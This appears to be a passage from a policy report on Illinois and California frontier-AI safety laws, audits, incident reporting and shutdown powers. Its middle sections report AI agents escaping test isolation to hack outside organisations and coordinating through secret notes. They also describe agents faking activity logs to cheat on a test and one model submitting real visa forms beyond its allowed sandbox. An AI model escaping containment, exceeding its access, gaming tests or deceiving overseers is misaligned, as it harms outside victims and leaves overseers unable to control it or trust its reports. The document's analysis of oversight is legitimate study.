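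Edly-Allen said the audits were meant to ensure compliance. At the House hearing, Representative Bob Morgan questioned why anyone would oppose independent verification. Supporters of the earlier California and New York laws had also wanted audits, but the final laws did not require them, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Didech's January bill had included audits, according to the summary in the Illinois General Assembly's *HB4705* (2026).

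From January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as large if that is later, a developer must hire an independent auditor every year. The process works like this:

1. The developer chooses and pays an auditor with experience of using experts in frontier-model safety. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment may not depend on the result.
2. The auditor gets access to whatever it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents. The developer may make it read them on the premises and forbid it to take notes.
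3. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", describes any material departures and assesses the company's internal controls.
4. Within 30 days, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and sends the redacted copy to the state.

The audit covers the part of the act on frameworks and transparency reports. It does not directly cover the separate duty to report critical safety incidents, although an auditor might notice an unreported incident while checking the company's incident response.

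An audit also does not establish whether a model is safe. Wisor acknowledged that a developer could do everything in its framework, and have an auditor confirm it, and the model could still be "a risky thing to have out in the world". An audit makes a company's promises more believable but no more demanding, and it gives the company another reason to keep them vague.

### "Auditors who don't exist"

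One opponent told the House hearing that the bill required companies to hire "auditors who don't exist". Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of start-ups and smaller AI companies, made the narrower claim that no American company was accredited to audit frontier models. Wisor replied that specialist firms already evaluated AI and that large accounting firms such as Deloitte and KPMG could do some of the work, according to The Center Square's *AI safety regulations advance in Springfield, despite industry concern* (2026). Kudon and Wisor could both be right, because a firm can be competent to audit AI before an accreditation system exists.

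Curran had raised a similar problem on May 13, saying that nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor. Amendments the following week specified who could conduct an audit and what it should contain. Anthropic, the Secure AI Project, Senate Republicans and the state's emergency management agency all contributed requests or recommendations, so a company that would be audited helped shape the audit rules.

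TechNet, a technology industry coalition, still objected. Its representative, Ninia Linero, told a committee on May 20 that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications. She had a point about standards, because nobody has agreed on detailed ones for auditing AI safety frameworks. The act tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which accountants have for company finances.

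How subjective the audits are will depend largely on how companies word their promises. An auditor can check whether a developer ran a promised test before release. A promise of "appropriate" safeguards is much harder to check, but the company chose that word and can replace it with something more definite. Whatever the auditor concludes, only the Attorney General can seek a penalty, and a court would have to agree that the developer had broken the law.

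The history of electricity, one of Didech's examples, offers some support for starting audits before the standards are complete. Insurers sent an engineer, William Merrill, to inspect the wiring at Chicago's 1893 world's fair. The next year he opened the testing laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories, and private inspectors helped write electrical standards that cities later adopted. But insurers wanted honest inspections because they had to pay for fires, whereas an AI auditor will work for the company it audits. The auditor may be reluctant to lose a client because there are only a handful of large frontier developers. SB 315 forbids payment that depends on the audit's result, but auditors will still want to be hired again the next year.

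Kudon also called audits an "expensive requirement" for start-ups with few or no lawyers. The objection is weak because the requirement applies only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. He replied that $500 million was not much money in a fast-growing industry, but a company with that much revenue can afford a lawyer. His worry about start-ups that adapt open models is more reasonable, because the act counts the original training towards the compute threshold. A start-up that modifies a very large open model might therefore have to publish basic facts about it and report incidents, though it would not need an audit.

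Amendments also moved the main deadline from 2027 to 2028, which gives auditors about a year and a half to prepare. The delay has a drawback if, as Wisor told legislators, model capabilities double every four months. At that rate they would double almost five times between the House vote and the first day of the audit requirement, a roughly 28-fold increase. "Capabilities" is too vague for such a precise figure, but auditors will face much stronger models than legislators had in mind.

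Kudon's best argument was about consistency, since companies had hoped three states would have the same rules. The audit requirement is the largest departure from that plan, and it could complicate a move to federal standards. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out that Illinois will let developers follow an equivalent federal standard instead of its own only if the federal standard requires audits at least as strict. In practice, though, a company needs only one good audit a year and can show the same report to every state.

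Michigan's House Bill 4668, which Republican Representative Sarah Lightner introduced in 2025, would also require large developers to hire outside auditors every year. In Massachusetts, Senator Barry Finegold proposed a bill that borrows from California's vetoed SB 1047. Neither had become law by December 2026.

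## The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 and California's response

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped onto the internet and hacked another company. Over the next two months, Anthropic and Meta confirmed similar break-ins. Nobody had told these agents to attack anyone outside the tests, unlike the attack on the Monterrey water utility, which a person had directed. California's catastrophic-harm law had been in force since January, but a state official said the OpenAI hack fell below its reporting threshold. By November, Governor Newsom was recommending much stricter rules, some of them from the bill he had vetoed in 2024.

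### What the agents did

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data that other developers publish. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the company was testing how well its models could hack, with their safeguards reduced to show their full abilities. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure, then Hugging Face's systems.

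In the attack, the agents tried to steal the answers to the test. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 1,200 agents found a message board where agents left each other secret notes, and that about 700 joined the attack. METR, the testing nonprofit, later found that agents had also faked parts of their activity logs.

The attack lasted about two and a half days, according to the Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened a lawsuit against OpenAI in November. OpenAI says it did not learn of the attack until Hugging Face told it days later. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI also admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important.

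Other cases came out more slowly. OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website in May, and the public learned of it from Reuters in September. In June, an OpenAI agent got into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Fortune reported that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by October 16, most of them from May or June.

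Anthropic said in July that its Claude models had broken into three outside organisations, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. By September 9 it had disclosed four such incidents, all during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic reported no sign that the models had tried to hide their actions. But it judged that they had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems were real.

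In October, Anthropic disclosed a case that involved no hacking. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised.

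In the Hugging Face attack and the Anthropic cases, a developer was testing a model, the barrier around the test failed, and the model continued its task outside it. Engineers can repair a barrier once they know it has failed. But Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that developers often disclosed these incidents weeks or months later, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them.

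### Why SB 53 did not clearly require a report

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and the Hugging Face attack plainly fails to match three of them.

Unauthorised access to a model's weights counts only if it causes death or injury. The Attorney General alleges that swarms of agents gained administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems in one attack. Even if the agents had reached the weights, the attack would not have counted, because nobody was hurt.

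Nor had a catastrophic risk materialised, since the harm was nowhere near the law's thresholds.

Loss of control is the most natural description of what happened. OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. But the loss-of-control clause also requires death or injury, and victims of a break-in normally lose data and money. Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the switch to incidents that result in harm among the 2025 concessions to the bill's opponents.

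The clause on deception comes closest to covering the break-ins, because it requires no injury and seems to fit agents that fake their own logs. The clause exempts tests designed to provoke deception, but OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, so the exemption probably does not apply. The developer must then decide whether the deception demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk". Hundreds of agents cooperating in an unauthorised attack could well meet that standard, though OpenAI could argue that the agents were only trying to cheat on a test.

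Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told an Assembly hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold". METR and Redwood Research, another AI research group, did not publish their findings about the secret messages and faked logs until late August, so Snow may not have known the facts that best fit the deception clause. His office later told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

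The July 2025 draft would probably have covered the faked logs, so this gap came from the late amendments. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the August hearing, said it was "no secret" that no frontier company met the law's reporting thresholds when it passed.

The visa applications injured nobody, and submitting a form to the wrong website is weak evidence that a model might kill 50 people. Anthropic told the federal government about the applications anyway.

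### What California has been told

The public does not yet know how many incident reports California has received, because the Office of Emergency Services will not begin publishing its annual anonymised totals until 2027, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). At the August hearing, Bauer-Kahan said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". A total of zero would not show whether companies were complying, since they could have broken the law by not reporting incidents, or nothing could have met the law's definitions.

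OpenAI told European officials directly about the Hugging Face attack, according to a September 2026 policy brief from GovAI, an AI policy research organisation (Zaheed Kara, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*). The European rules also have a weakness, because they do not require an independent investigation or routine sharing of lessons between competing developers.

Kara recommends that governments require reports of near misses and of incidents during training, testing and internal use. He would also require developers to preserve specified data and submit to independent investigation after serious incidents. To encourage candour, he suggests testing some legal protection for companies that report early. These proposals fit the 2026 incidents well, because nearly all the break-ins were near misses by the standards of a law about mass casualties.

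In August OpenAI also called for SB 53 to be amended to require monitoring of models under training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. This was a notable shift for a company that had opposed SB 1047. The proposed wording is narrow, though, and would cover the Hugging Face incident but not the visa forms or an attack that stayed inside OpenAI's own systems. A duty to monitor also wouldn't by itself require developers to tell the state what they found.

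### Alarm in September

According to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in early September, warning that AI could "kill all humans", and former colleagues quickly agreed. One of them, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* newsletter (September 2026), though he considered current models low-risk.

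In 2023, other experts had given much the same warning as Coxon, but by September 2026 the public had also read about the break-ins. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking for a slowdown in development, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called for one. President Trump dismissed such calls as a "conspiracy".

California Governor Newsom issued *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) on September 18. Its recitals cite apparent attempts by individuals to make biological weapons with AI products, and agents working alone and together to defeat companies' security. The order gave state agencies until November 16 to recommend changes to the law. Newsom asked about outside evaluators, independent checks on companies' safety frameworks, a way to shut models down, and reports of "a range of loss-of-control incidents".

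### Rules for auditors, but no duty to hire one

Newsom had already signed two laws on AI auditing that month, neither of which requires frontier developers to hire an auditor. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, has the state's Government Operations Agency designate "independent verification organizations", expert bodies that assess the risks of AI systems. AB 1405, by Bauer-Kahan, creates a public registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence.

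CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) contains the bill's successive versions. At first, the Attorney General would have approved private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. Later drafts dropped that presumption and created a seven-member state commission to write voluntary standards. The final version dropped the commission and gave the agency until January 1, 2028, to act.

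The California Chamber of Commerce raised reasonable objections to the commission. It argued that seven people could not know enough to set standards for medicine, banking, transport and every other field that uses AI. It also worried that "voluntary" standards might become compulsory in practice without the public comment and court review that state regulations normally go through. *SB 813* (2026), a July staff analysis from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, includes both objections.

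The same analysis lists several earlier California bills that lost their audit requirements or failed. Industry groups had argued that compulsory audits made little sense when the auditing profession was "virtually non-existent". Staff concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of rules on who could audit and by what standards. This conclusion takes the industry's explanation at face value, but if that explanation is right, SB 813 and AB 1405 remove much of the objection to a later mandate.

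On September 10, Newsom signed SB 1119, which requires operators of companion chatbots to undergo independent child-safety audits, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. A company may still need no outside audit for a model that can break into a hospital's network.

### The state's lawsuit against OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco on November 16, in the first state lawsuit over the cyberattacks. He relied on California's unfair-competition law and on public nuisance, an old doctrine that lets officials stop activities that endanger the community. He asked the court to order safer testing and make OpenAI pay for its violations.

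Bonta's complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that the company missed or ignored signs of escape in the preceding weeks while assuring the public that it kept its tests under strict control. On this account, the attack was mostly a human failure rather than a case of a machine unpredictably going rogue, and ordinary law can deal with it.

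These are allegations, and OpenAI disputes how the suit portrays it. Its spokesman said the suit appeared to single the company out for a problem that "every major AI lab" had identified. Anthropic's and Meta's models had also broken into outside systems, which supports his objection but is no defence to a charge of misleading the public. Bonta had said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*.

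Some of the more than 80 losses of control may have been trivial. Bonta described Hugging Face as "only one of 80 known incidents", which makes the others sound similar, but OpenAI had not given his office detailed information about all of them.

The state learned that figure through Bonta's investigation, not through SB 53. He says that even with subpoenas, his office received mostly published material, company blog posts and redacted messages. A broader reporting law would not guarantee full answers, but the state would learn of an incident before it had to open an investigation.

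### What the November report recommends

Newsom released the agencies' report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on November 18. Four outside experts advised on it, including Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office, and Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who studies legal rules for AI. Several of its ideas go back to SB 1047.

| Subject | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, in force | November 2026 recommendations |
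|---|---|---|---|
| Safety standard | Reasonable care, which a court would judge | The developer's own framework | Baseline standards from the state |
| Outside checks | Yearly audits from 2026 | None | Independent testing during training, development and deployment |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, mostly after an injury | Within 48 hours, for more kinds of incident |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down copies it controls | No duty | Developer must show it can, and the state can order it |
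| AI that designs its successors | No provision | No provision | State may impose a cap |

#### Standards and independent testing

Supporters of state standards argue that companies should not set the rules they have to follow. Newsom said that federal policy was "allowing the fox to guard the henhouse" (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). A milder version of this criticism applies to SB 53, because it enforces only the promises a developer chooses to make.

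It is less clear who would have to meet the standards. Newsom's announcement refers to "all AI developers", while UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes duties for major developers of advanced models. The narrower wording might exempt small start-ups.

Licensed verification organisations would turn the standards into tests, keep assessing the models and give regulators unredacted findings. The state could revoke the licence of any organisation that lacked independence or skill. According to CalMatters, Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies. The report therefore suggests that officials might assign auditors to companies. That would go further than Illinois, where developers choose their own auditors.

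In the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, for example, OpenAI decided which questions METR and Redwood could ask. It let them study only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. At the company's request, the researchers also agreed not to assess its safeguards or how well it had responded. They still found important facts within these limits.

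#### Reporting within 48 hours

A 48-hour deadline would be shorter than even New York's. The obvious reason for it is that developers took so long to disclose the break-ins. But the current deadline runs from the day a company discovers an incident, and OpenAI did not notice the Hugging Face attack until the victim called. If the new deadline works the same way, a company with poor monitoring could meet it and still report an incident long after it happened.

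Widening the list of reportable incidents would probably do more good than shortening the deadline to 48 hours, because companies do not have to report most events of this kind at all. The recommendations would also extend whistleblower protection to former employees and to contractors, who lost it in the late amendments of 2025.

#### Emergency shutdown

Officials could order a developer to halt a model if there was compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that humans would lose control. CalMatters describes the power as a last resort for when a company refuses to act. The order would take effect at once, and the developer could then ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that worked and lift the order when the danger passed.

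Health inspectors have a similar power to close a restaurant immediately and settle any dispute later. But an inspector can see an infestation, while an official assessing an AI model would depend heavily on information from its developer. A mistaken order could also cut off hospitals and businesses that use the model, which is a good reason for the limits.

A shutdown order would have done little about the Hugging Face attack, which had ended before OpenAI knew about it. An order also could not shut down copies of an open model on other people's computers. Senator Wiener told Mission Local that "the genie is out of the bottle" for open models. The power would be most useful when a danger lasts for days or weeks and one company still controls the model.

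#### Limits on AI that designs its successors

In recursive self-improvement, an AI model designs a better model, which designs a better one still, without human input. Because people might then no longer understand or control how AI was developing, the report recommends that developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI research, and that the state be able to cap the practice.

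Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who supports the plan, gives the most urgent version of the argument in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*. He thinks full recursive self-improvement could become possible by summer 2027 and might make progress 2 to 20 times faster. At ten times the present speed, a year's progress would take about five weeks, and no legislature could keep up.

This is a forecast, much like the one Wiener relied on in 2024. The break-ins show that developers can lose control of agents during tests, but they provide little evidence of how soon AI will run its own research. The cap therefore needs separate evidence, which the disclosure rule would help supply. Officials could also hardly enforce a cap without knowing how much computing power each company was using.

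### What Newsom says changed

Newsom has not said that he was wrong to veto SB 1047. When Mission Local asked about the veto, his spokeswoman replied that he had signed SB 53 the next year and that the law was "designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". In his November announcement, he cited "dozens" of incidents in which models escaped from tests, along with companies' growing efforts to use AI to build AI.

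That explanation is mostly consistent with the veto message, which had asked for evidence about how models were developing, because by 2026 the governor had some. It fits the wider reporting duty best, since the incidents directly exposed the gap in reporting. It justifies the audits less well, because companies were already assessing their own work in 2024 and the disadvantage of that was clear before the break-ins.

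His view of regulation's economic effects has changed more. In 2024 he feared that SB 1047 would hold back innovation. In his 2026 order he declared that California's laws have proved economic growth "fully compatible" with regulation, and noted that 32 of the top 50 private AI companies are in the state. SB 53 had then been in force for less than nine months and mainly required companies to publish documents, so its record is weak evidence about the economic effects of compulsory testing or a shutdown power.

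Wiener felt vindicated and said that critics who had called people like him "doomers" had been wrong. He also believed that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack. Its reporting requirement probably would have, because the bill counted a model acting without a user's request as an incident if that raised the risk of a critical harm.

It is less clear that the California Legislature's *SB 1047* would have prevented the attack. Its ban did not apply to a model that a company used only for training or "reasonable evaluation", which is roughly what OpenAI was doing. The bill's security duties and yearly audits might have exposed the weak test environment, though an audit at the wrong time could have missed it. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that the bill would have advanced state AI policy by about two years, which seems a fair estimate of the delay the veto caused.

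### Objections to going further

Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, who had urged Newsom to veto SB 1047, said after the break-ins that they did not regret doing so. Khanna still preferred federal regulation and wanted a national institute to oversee reinforcement learning, a method of training models by rewarding success. He blamed that method for the OpenAI incident.

The federal government had begun to respond by then. In October, President Trump's AI task force said developers must disclose incidents immediately and appointed a Defense Department official to design the process. Hoefer also describes new federal guidance on preparing for incidents, but it is voluntary. The agreement major developers signed with the White House is also nonbinding. Newsom has asked Congress to adopt California's plan or treat it as a minimum, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations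 Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

Some critics think SB 53 is useful because it is modest. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* warns that even the current reports may become a formality, since large developers must file quarterly risk summaries whether or not anything has changed. More reports would make that worse if nobody at the state read them. But if five companies each reported 80 incidents a year, the state would receive about eight a week, which a small expert staff could handle.

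Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, said the company was encouraged by the November report's attention to independent evaluation. Cuéllar had been one of the three leaders of the working group that Newsom convened after the 2024 veto, so he was now speaking for a regulated company about an approach he had helped develop.

Cuéllar also co-wrote a Carnegie Endowment study that defends SB 53 as a way of gathering evidence for later laws. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) says the law "will not, and should not, be the final chapter" and argues that California still needs fuller incident reports and a response to recursive self-improvement. Cuéllar finished his work on the study before joining Anthropic, and another contributor has since joined the state's Office of Emergency Services. Few people understand both the models and the law, and the companies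 and the state are hiring from the same small group.

The recommendations cover only catastrophic risk, not discrimination, job loss or harm to children's mental health. The experts who advised on the report argue that auditors who learn to test for catastrophic risk could later test for other harms.

### Before the legislature returns on December 7

None of the November recommendations is law. California's legislators can introduce new bills when they return to Sacramento on December 7, 2026. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, has promised to work quickly with legislators to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law". He has not made as specific a promise about capping AI research, which may be the hardest proposal to pass.

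The politics look favourable. Wiblin notes that Democrats hold more than two-thirds of both houses of California's legislature and that the Assembly's Speaker has called AI safety a top priority. He considers a court challenge a bigger threat than Congress, and has heard that a bill to override state AI laws has little chance of passing there before January. Wiener will not write the next state bill, because voters elected him in November to Nancy Pelosi's seat in Congress, where he has promised to introduce AI safety legislation.

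If the testing requirement took effect in 2027, it could begin before California had approved anyone to do the tests. SB 813 gives the Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to set up the system of verification organisations, although Newsom has told state agencies to move faster.

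## What the incidents show about the risk of catastrophe

Nobody died in the break-ins of 2026, and no known loss came anywhere near $1 billion. Newsom and others still cited them as a reason for stricter laws against catastrophic harm. Their argument takes several steps:

1. AI agents have broken into outside organisations, although nobody told them to.
2. Models can therefore carry out real attacks, and developers' safeguards sometimes fail to stop them.
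3. As models improve, such incidents will become more common and more serious.
4. Some of them could eventually kill more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property.
5. The chance of this is high enough to justify the cost of regulation.

The developers confirmed the break-ins, so hardly anyone disputes that models can attack real systems or that safeguards fail. The claim that incidents will get worse is a forecast. Ziosi and colleagues wrote in a November study for the Carnegie Endowment that incidents are likely to become "more frequent and consequential". The weakest part of the argument is the step from break-ins to mass death or a billion-dollar loss.

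### Capability, safeguards and the size of the loss

An incident can show that a model has some ability, that a safeguard fails, or that losses can reach a certain size. The break-ins showed that models can hack. People could still doubt, after a good test score, that a model would get into a real company's systems, but the attack on Hugging Face left no doubt that it could. Two of OpenAI's safeguards also failed in that attack. The barrier around the test didn't contain the model, and OpenAI's monitoring missed the escape.

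The break-ins are much weaker evidence of how large the losses could be. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that the Hugging Face attack did no physical damage, so it probably falls outside the European duty to report serious harm to property. California's law also counts lost data, but nobody has reported losing data worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

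A break-in shows that the intruder has the skill to get in and that the victim's defences were weak. How much damage follows depends on what the victim's computers control, whether the effects spread to other organisations, how soon somebody notices, and what the intruder is after. OpenAI's agents were trying to get the answers to a test, which they could take without destroying anything.

Attacks that did not involve AI agents are better evidence of how much damage a cyberattack can do. In 2017 Russian military hackers released NotPetya, a program that spread through Ukrainian accounting software and wiped computers around the world. The White House estimated the damage at more than $10 billion, ten times the threshold in the state laws. But people designed NotPetya to spread and destroy. Predicting a catastrophe from NotPetya and the 2026 break-ins requires assuming that an agent would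 do something similar without direction, or that a person would direct one to, and California's law does not count cyberattacks that people direct.

The gap is wider for biological weapons. Past pandemics show how many people a virus can kill, but no known incident shows that a model helped anyone make a biological weapon. Newsom's September order mentioned apparent attempts to make such weapons with AI products. The attempts are evidence that some people want to do this, but they don't show how close anyone came to succeeding.

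In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the Washington think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) wrote that catastrophic impacts were "still theoretical" but that the capabilities, especially in hacking, were not. He then called for the government to decide whether each frontier model is safe to release. Proof of a capability justifies making companies test for it. But an official who blocks a release also needs some idea of how much harm the model would do, and Sexton described catastrophic impacts as theoretical.

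### How safety engineers use near misses

Engineers often have to judge the risk of a disaster that has not happened yet. One method is to study near misses, events that could easily have become accidents. Herbert Heinrich made this idea famous in 1931. According to the Open University's *Assessing risk in engineering, work and life*, he studied about 1,500 organisations and concluded that for every major injury there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents that hurt nobody. Safety managers drew these numbers as a triangle and took it to mean that preventing small accidents would also make big ones rarer.

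Later researchers have had trouble reproducing Heinrich's ratio. It is also unsuitable for AI, because by "major injury" Heinrich meant one badly hurt worker rather than 50 deaths.

The evidence that minor incidents predict major ones is mixed. ISHN's *The safety triangle* describes research by the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, which found that less severe events in a mine helped to predict a later death in the same mine. But in 2006, a year after an explosion killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery, BP executive John Mogford warned other engineers not to "get seduced by personal accident measures". ISHN's *Accidents just happen* quotes him as saying that such measures do not warn of events like Texas City. Marriott went further in *Triangular fallacy*, arguing that minor and major accidents have few causal links, if any, and that focusing on minor ones draws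 attention away from the most dangerous hazards.

These findings are compatible because minor accidents share causes with some serious accidents but not others. A rock that bruises one miner could have killed another, and the difference is luck. Cuts and falls at a refinery mostly have different causes from the overfilling of a tower with flammable liquid. At Texas City, flammable vapour had escaped from the same unit several times in the previous decade, and managers would have learned more from those releases than from the injury rate.

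Nuclear power provides an even clearer example. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio while the reactor was running at 9 percent power. Operators found the problem after about 20 minutes. Eighteen months later, the same type of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where the reactor was near full power. Operators there took more than two hours to find the problem, and about half the core melted.

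Small failures help to predict a large one when the large one would begin in the same way. The break-ins are therefore a real warning about autonomous cyberattacks, because an agent that escapes from a test and attacks a website could attack a hospital by many of the same steps. They are almost no evidence about the risk of pandemics, because a flaw in a test environment has nothing to do with whether a model can teach a novice to grow a virus. Legislators had good reason to become more worried about hacking after the summer of 2026, but not to become equally worried about every item in the legal definition of catastrophic risk.

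Engineers also need to know what stopped a near miss from getting worse. LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that the state laws do not specify what investigation must follow an incident report or what evidence to keep. The state could learn that an agent broke into a company but never find out whether a second safeguard stopped the agent from going further or it had no reason to continue.

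### From small losses to large ones

Since Three Mile Island, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has estimated how likely near misses like the one in Ohio were to become full accidents. It multiplies the number of near misses by the chance that every remaining safeguard also fails.

Suppose developers lose control of AI agents 80 times a year, a number loosely based on OpenAI's count of more than 80 losses of control. The other numbers here are assumptions with no data behind them. In 1 case in 100, the agent reaches a system whose failure could be catastrophic. In 1 in 10 of those cases it starts to do serious damage, and in 1 in 10 of those nobody stops it in time. The expected number of catastrophes would then be 80 × 1/100 × 1/10 × 1/10, or 0.008 a year, or one every 125 years.

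The safeguards may not fail independently. An agent capable enough to reach a power grid may also be capable enough to fake its activity logs, as some of OpenAI's agents did. If the chance that nobody stops it rises from 1 in 10 to 1 in 2 as a result, the expected interval falls to 25 years. The incidents provide only the figure of 80 and limited evidence about faked logs, so the other numbers have to come from other sources.

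Another method is to measure how much rarer events become as they get larger. Seismologists can do this with earthquakes, because a region usually has about a tenth as many quakes for each one-point increase in magnitude. Suppose ten AI incidents a year each cost more than $1 million. A $1 billion incident is a thousand times as costly, which is three tenfold increases.

| If each tenfold rise in cost makes incidents | An incident above $1 billion happens about |
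|---|---|
| 3 times rarer | Once every 3 years |
| 10 times rarer | Once every 100 years |
| 100 times rarer | Once every 100,000 years |

Seismologists know roughly which row applies to earthquakes because they have recorded so many. Nobody has a comparable record of losses from AI agents, and companies have published few cost figures for known incidents. More incident reports would help narrow the range only if developers had to include an estimate of the damage.

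### The drug laws of 1938 and 1962

Supporters of strict AI laws often point to medicines, which American companies cannot sell without government approval. Congress built that system mostly in two steps, the first after a disaster at home and the second after one that had largely happened abroad.

In the 1930s, a company could sell a new drug without showing that it was safe. *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*, published in The Scientist, reports that 71 adults and 34 children died in the autumn of 1937 after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide for complaints as minor as a sore throat. The manufacturer had dissolved a useful drug in a poisonous solvent without testing the mixture. Selling an unsafe medicine was not in itself illegal, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the bottles only because an "elixir" was supposed to contain alcohol and this one had none. In 2026, California's Attorney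 General also had to find another legal basis, and turned to unfair-competition and nuisance law after an attack that SB 53 did not clearly cover.

The campaign for a new drug law had begun years before the deaths. The FDA's *Part II*, a history of the 1938 act, describes how the agency found President Franklin Roosevelt receptive, while journalists and consumer groups publicised dangerous products. *Food and drug legislation in the New Deal* covers the five-year fight between interest groups that followed. The deaths ended that fight, and Roosevelt signed the act in June 1938. It required companies to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. If the agency did not object within a set time, normally 60 days, the company could go ahead.

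Thalidomide, a sedative that went on sale in West Germany in 1957, caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 babies worldwide. An American company applied to sell it in 1960. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, thought the safety evidence was thin and kept asking for more. Reports from Britain of nerve damage in adult patients added to her doubts. She was still holding up the application when doctors abroad linked the drug to birth defects in late 1961. The company had meanwhile given tablets to more than 1,000 American doctors for trials, and at least 17 affected babies were born in the United States.

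Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, mainly over prices. His bill was struggling until the Washington Post reported Kelsey's story in July 1962. Congress unanimously passed an amended version within three months.

| | 1938 act | 1962 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Known victims in the US | 105 deaths | At least 17 babies with birth defects |
| Known victims abroad | None | About 10,000 babies |
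| Main new duty | Show that a drug is safe before selling it | Show that it also works, and wait for formal approval |
| Would that duty have prevented the harm? | Almost certainly | Mostly not |

The 1938 act suited the disaster that prompted it, since even a simple animal test would have exposed the poison. The 1962 amendments suited the thalidomide disaster much less well. Thalidomide was an effective sedative, so requiring proof of effectiveness would not have kept it off the market, and the 1938 safety rule had already kept it off. The amendments' stricter rules for drug trials were more relevant, because the American victims were exposed partly through trial tablets.

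Legislators could count the victims in both cases, even though most of the thalidomide victims lived in other countries. No country has had an AI catastrophe with victims to count. The break-ins are more like the nerve damage that Kelsey read about, a smaller harm that suggested the maker did not understand its product well enough. Just as she could justify asking for more data without predicting birth defects, a state can justify asking developers for more test results without predicting a catastrophe.

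But people remember Kelsey because thalidomide was a disaster. A reviewer who holds up a harmless drug on equally reasonable grounds delays treatment for patients and gets no such recognition. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the 1962 amendments had cut the number of new drugs by more than half without much improving their quality, though other economists have disputed how much of the fall the law caused. Reason's *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, a review of the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's history of the FDA, emphasises how officials used opportunities to expand the agency's influence. A state that acquires the power to shut down AI models may also find it hard to give up.

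### How disasters lead to laws

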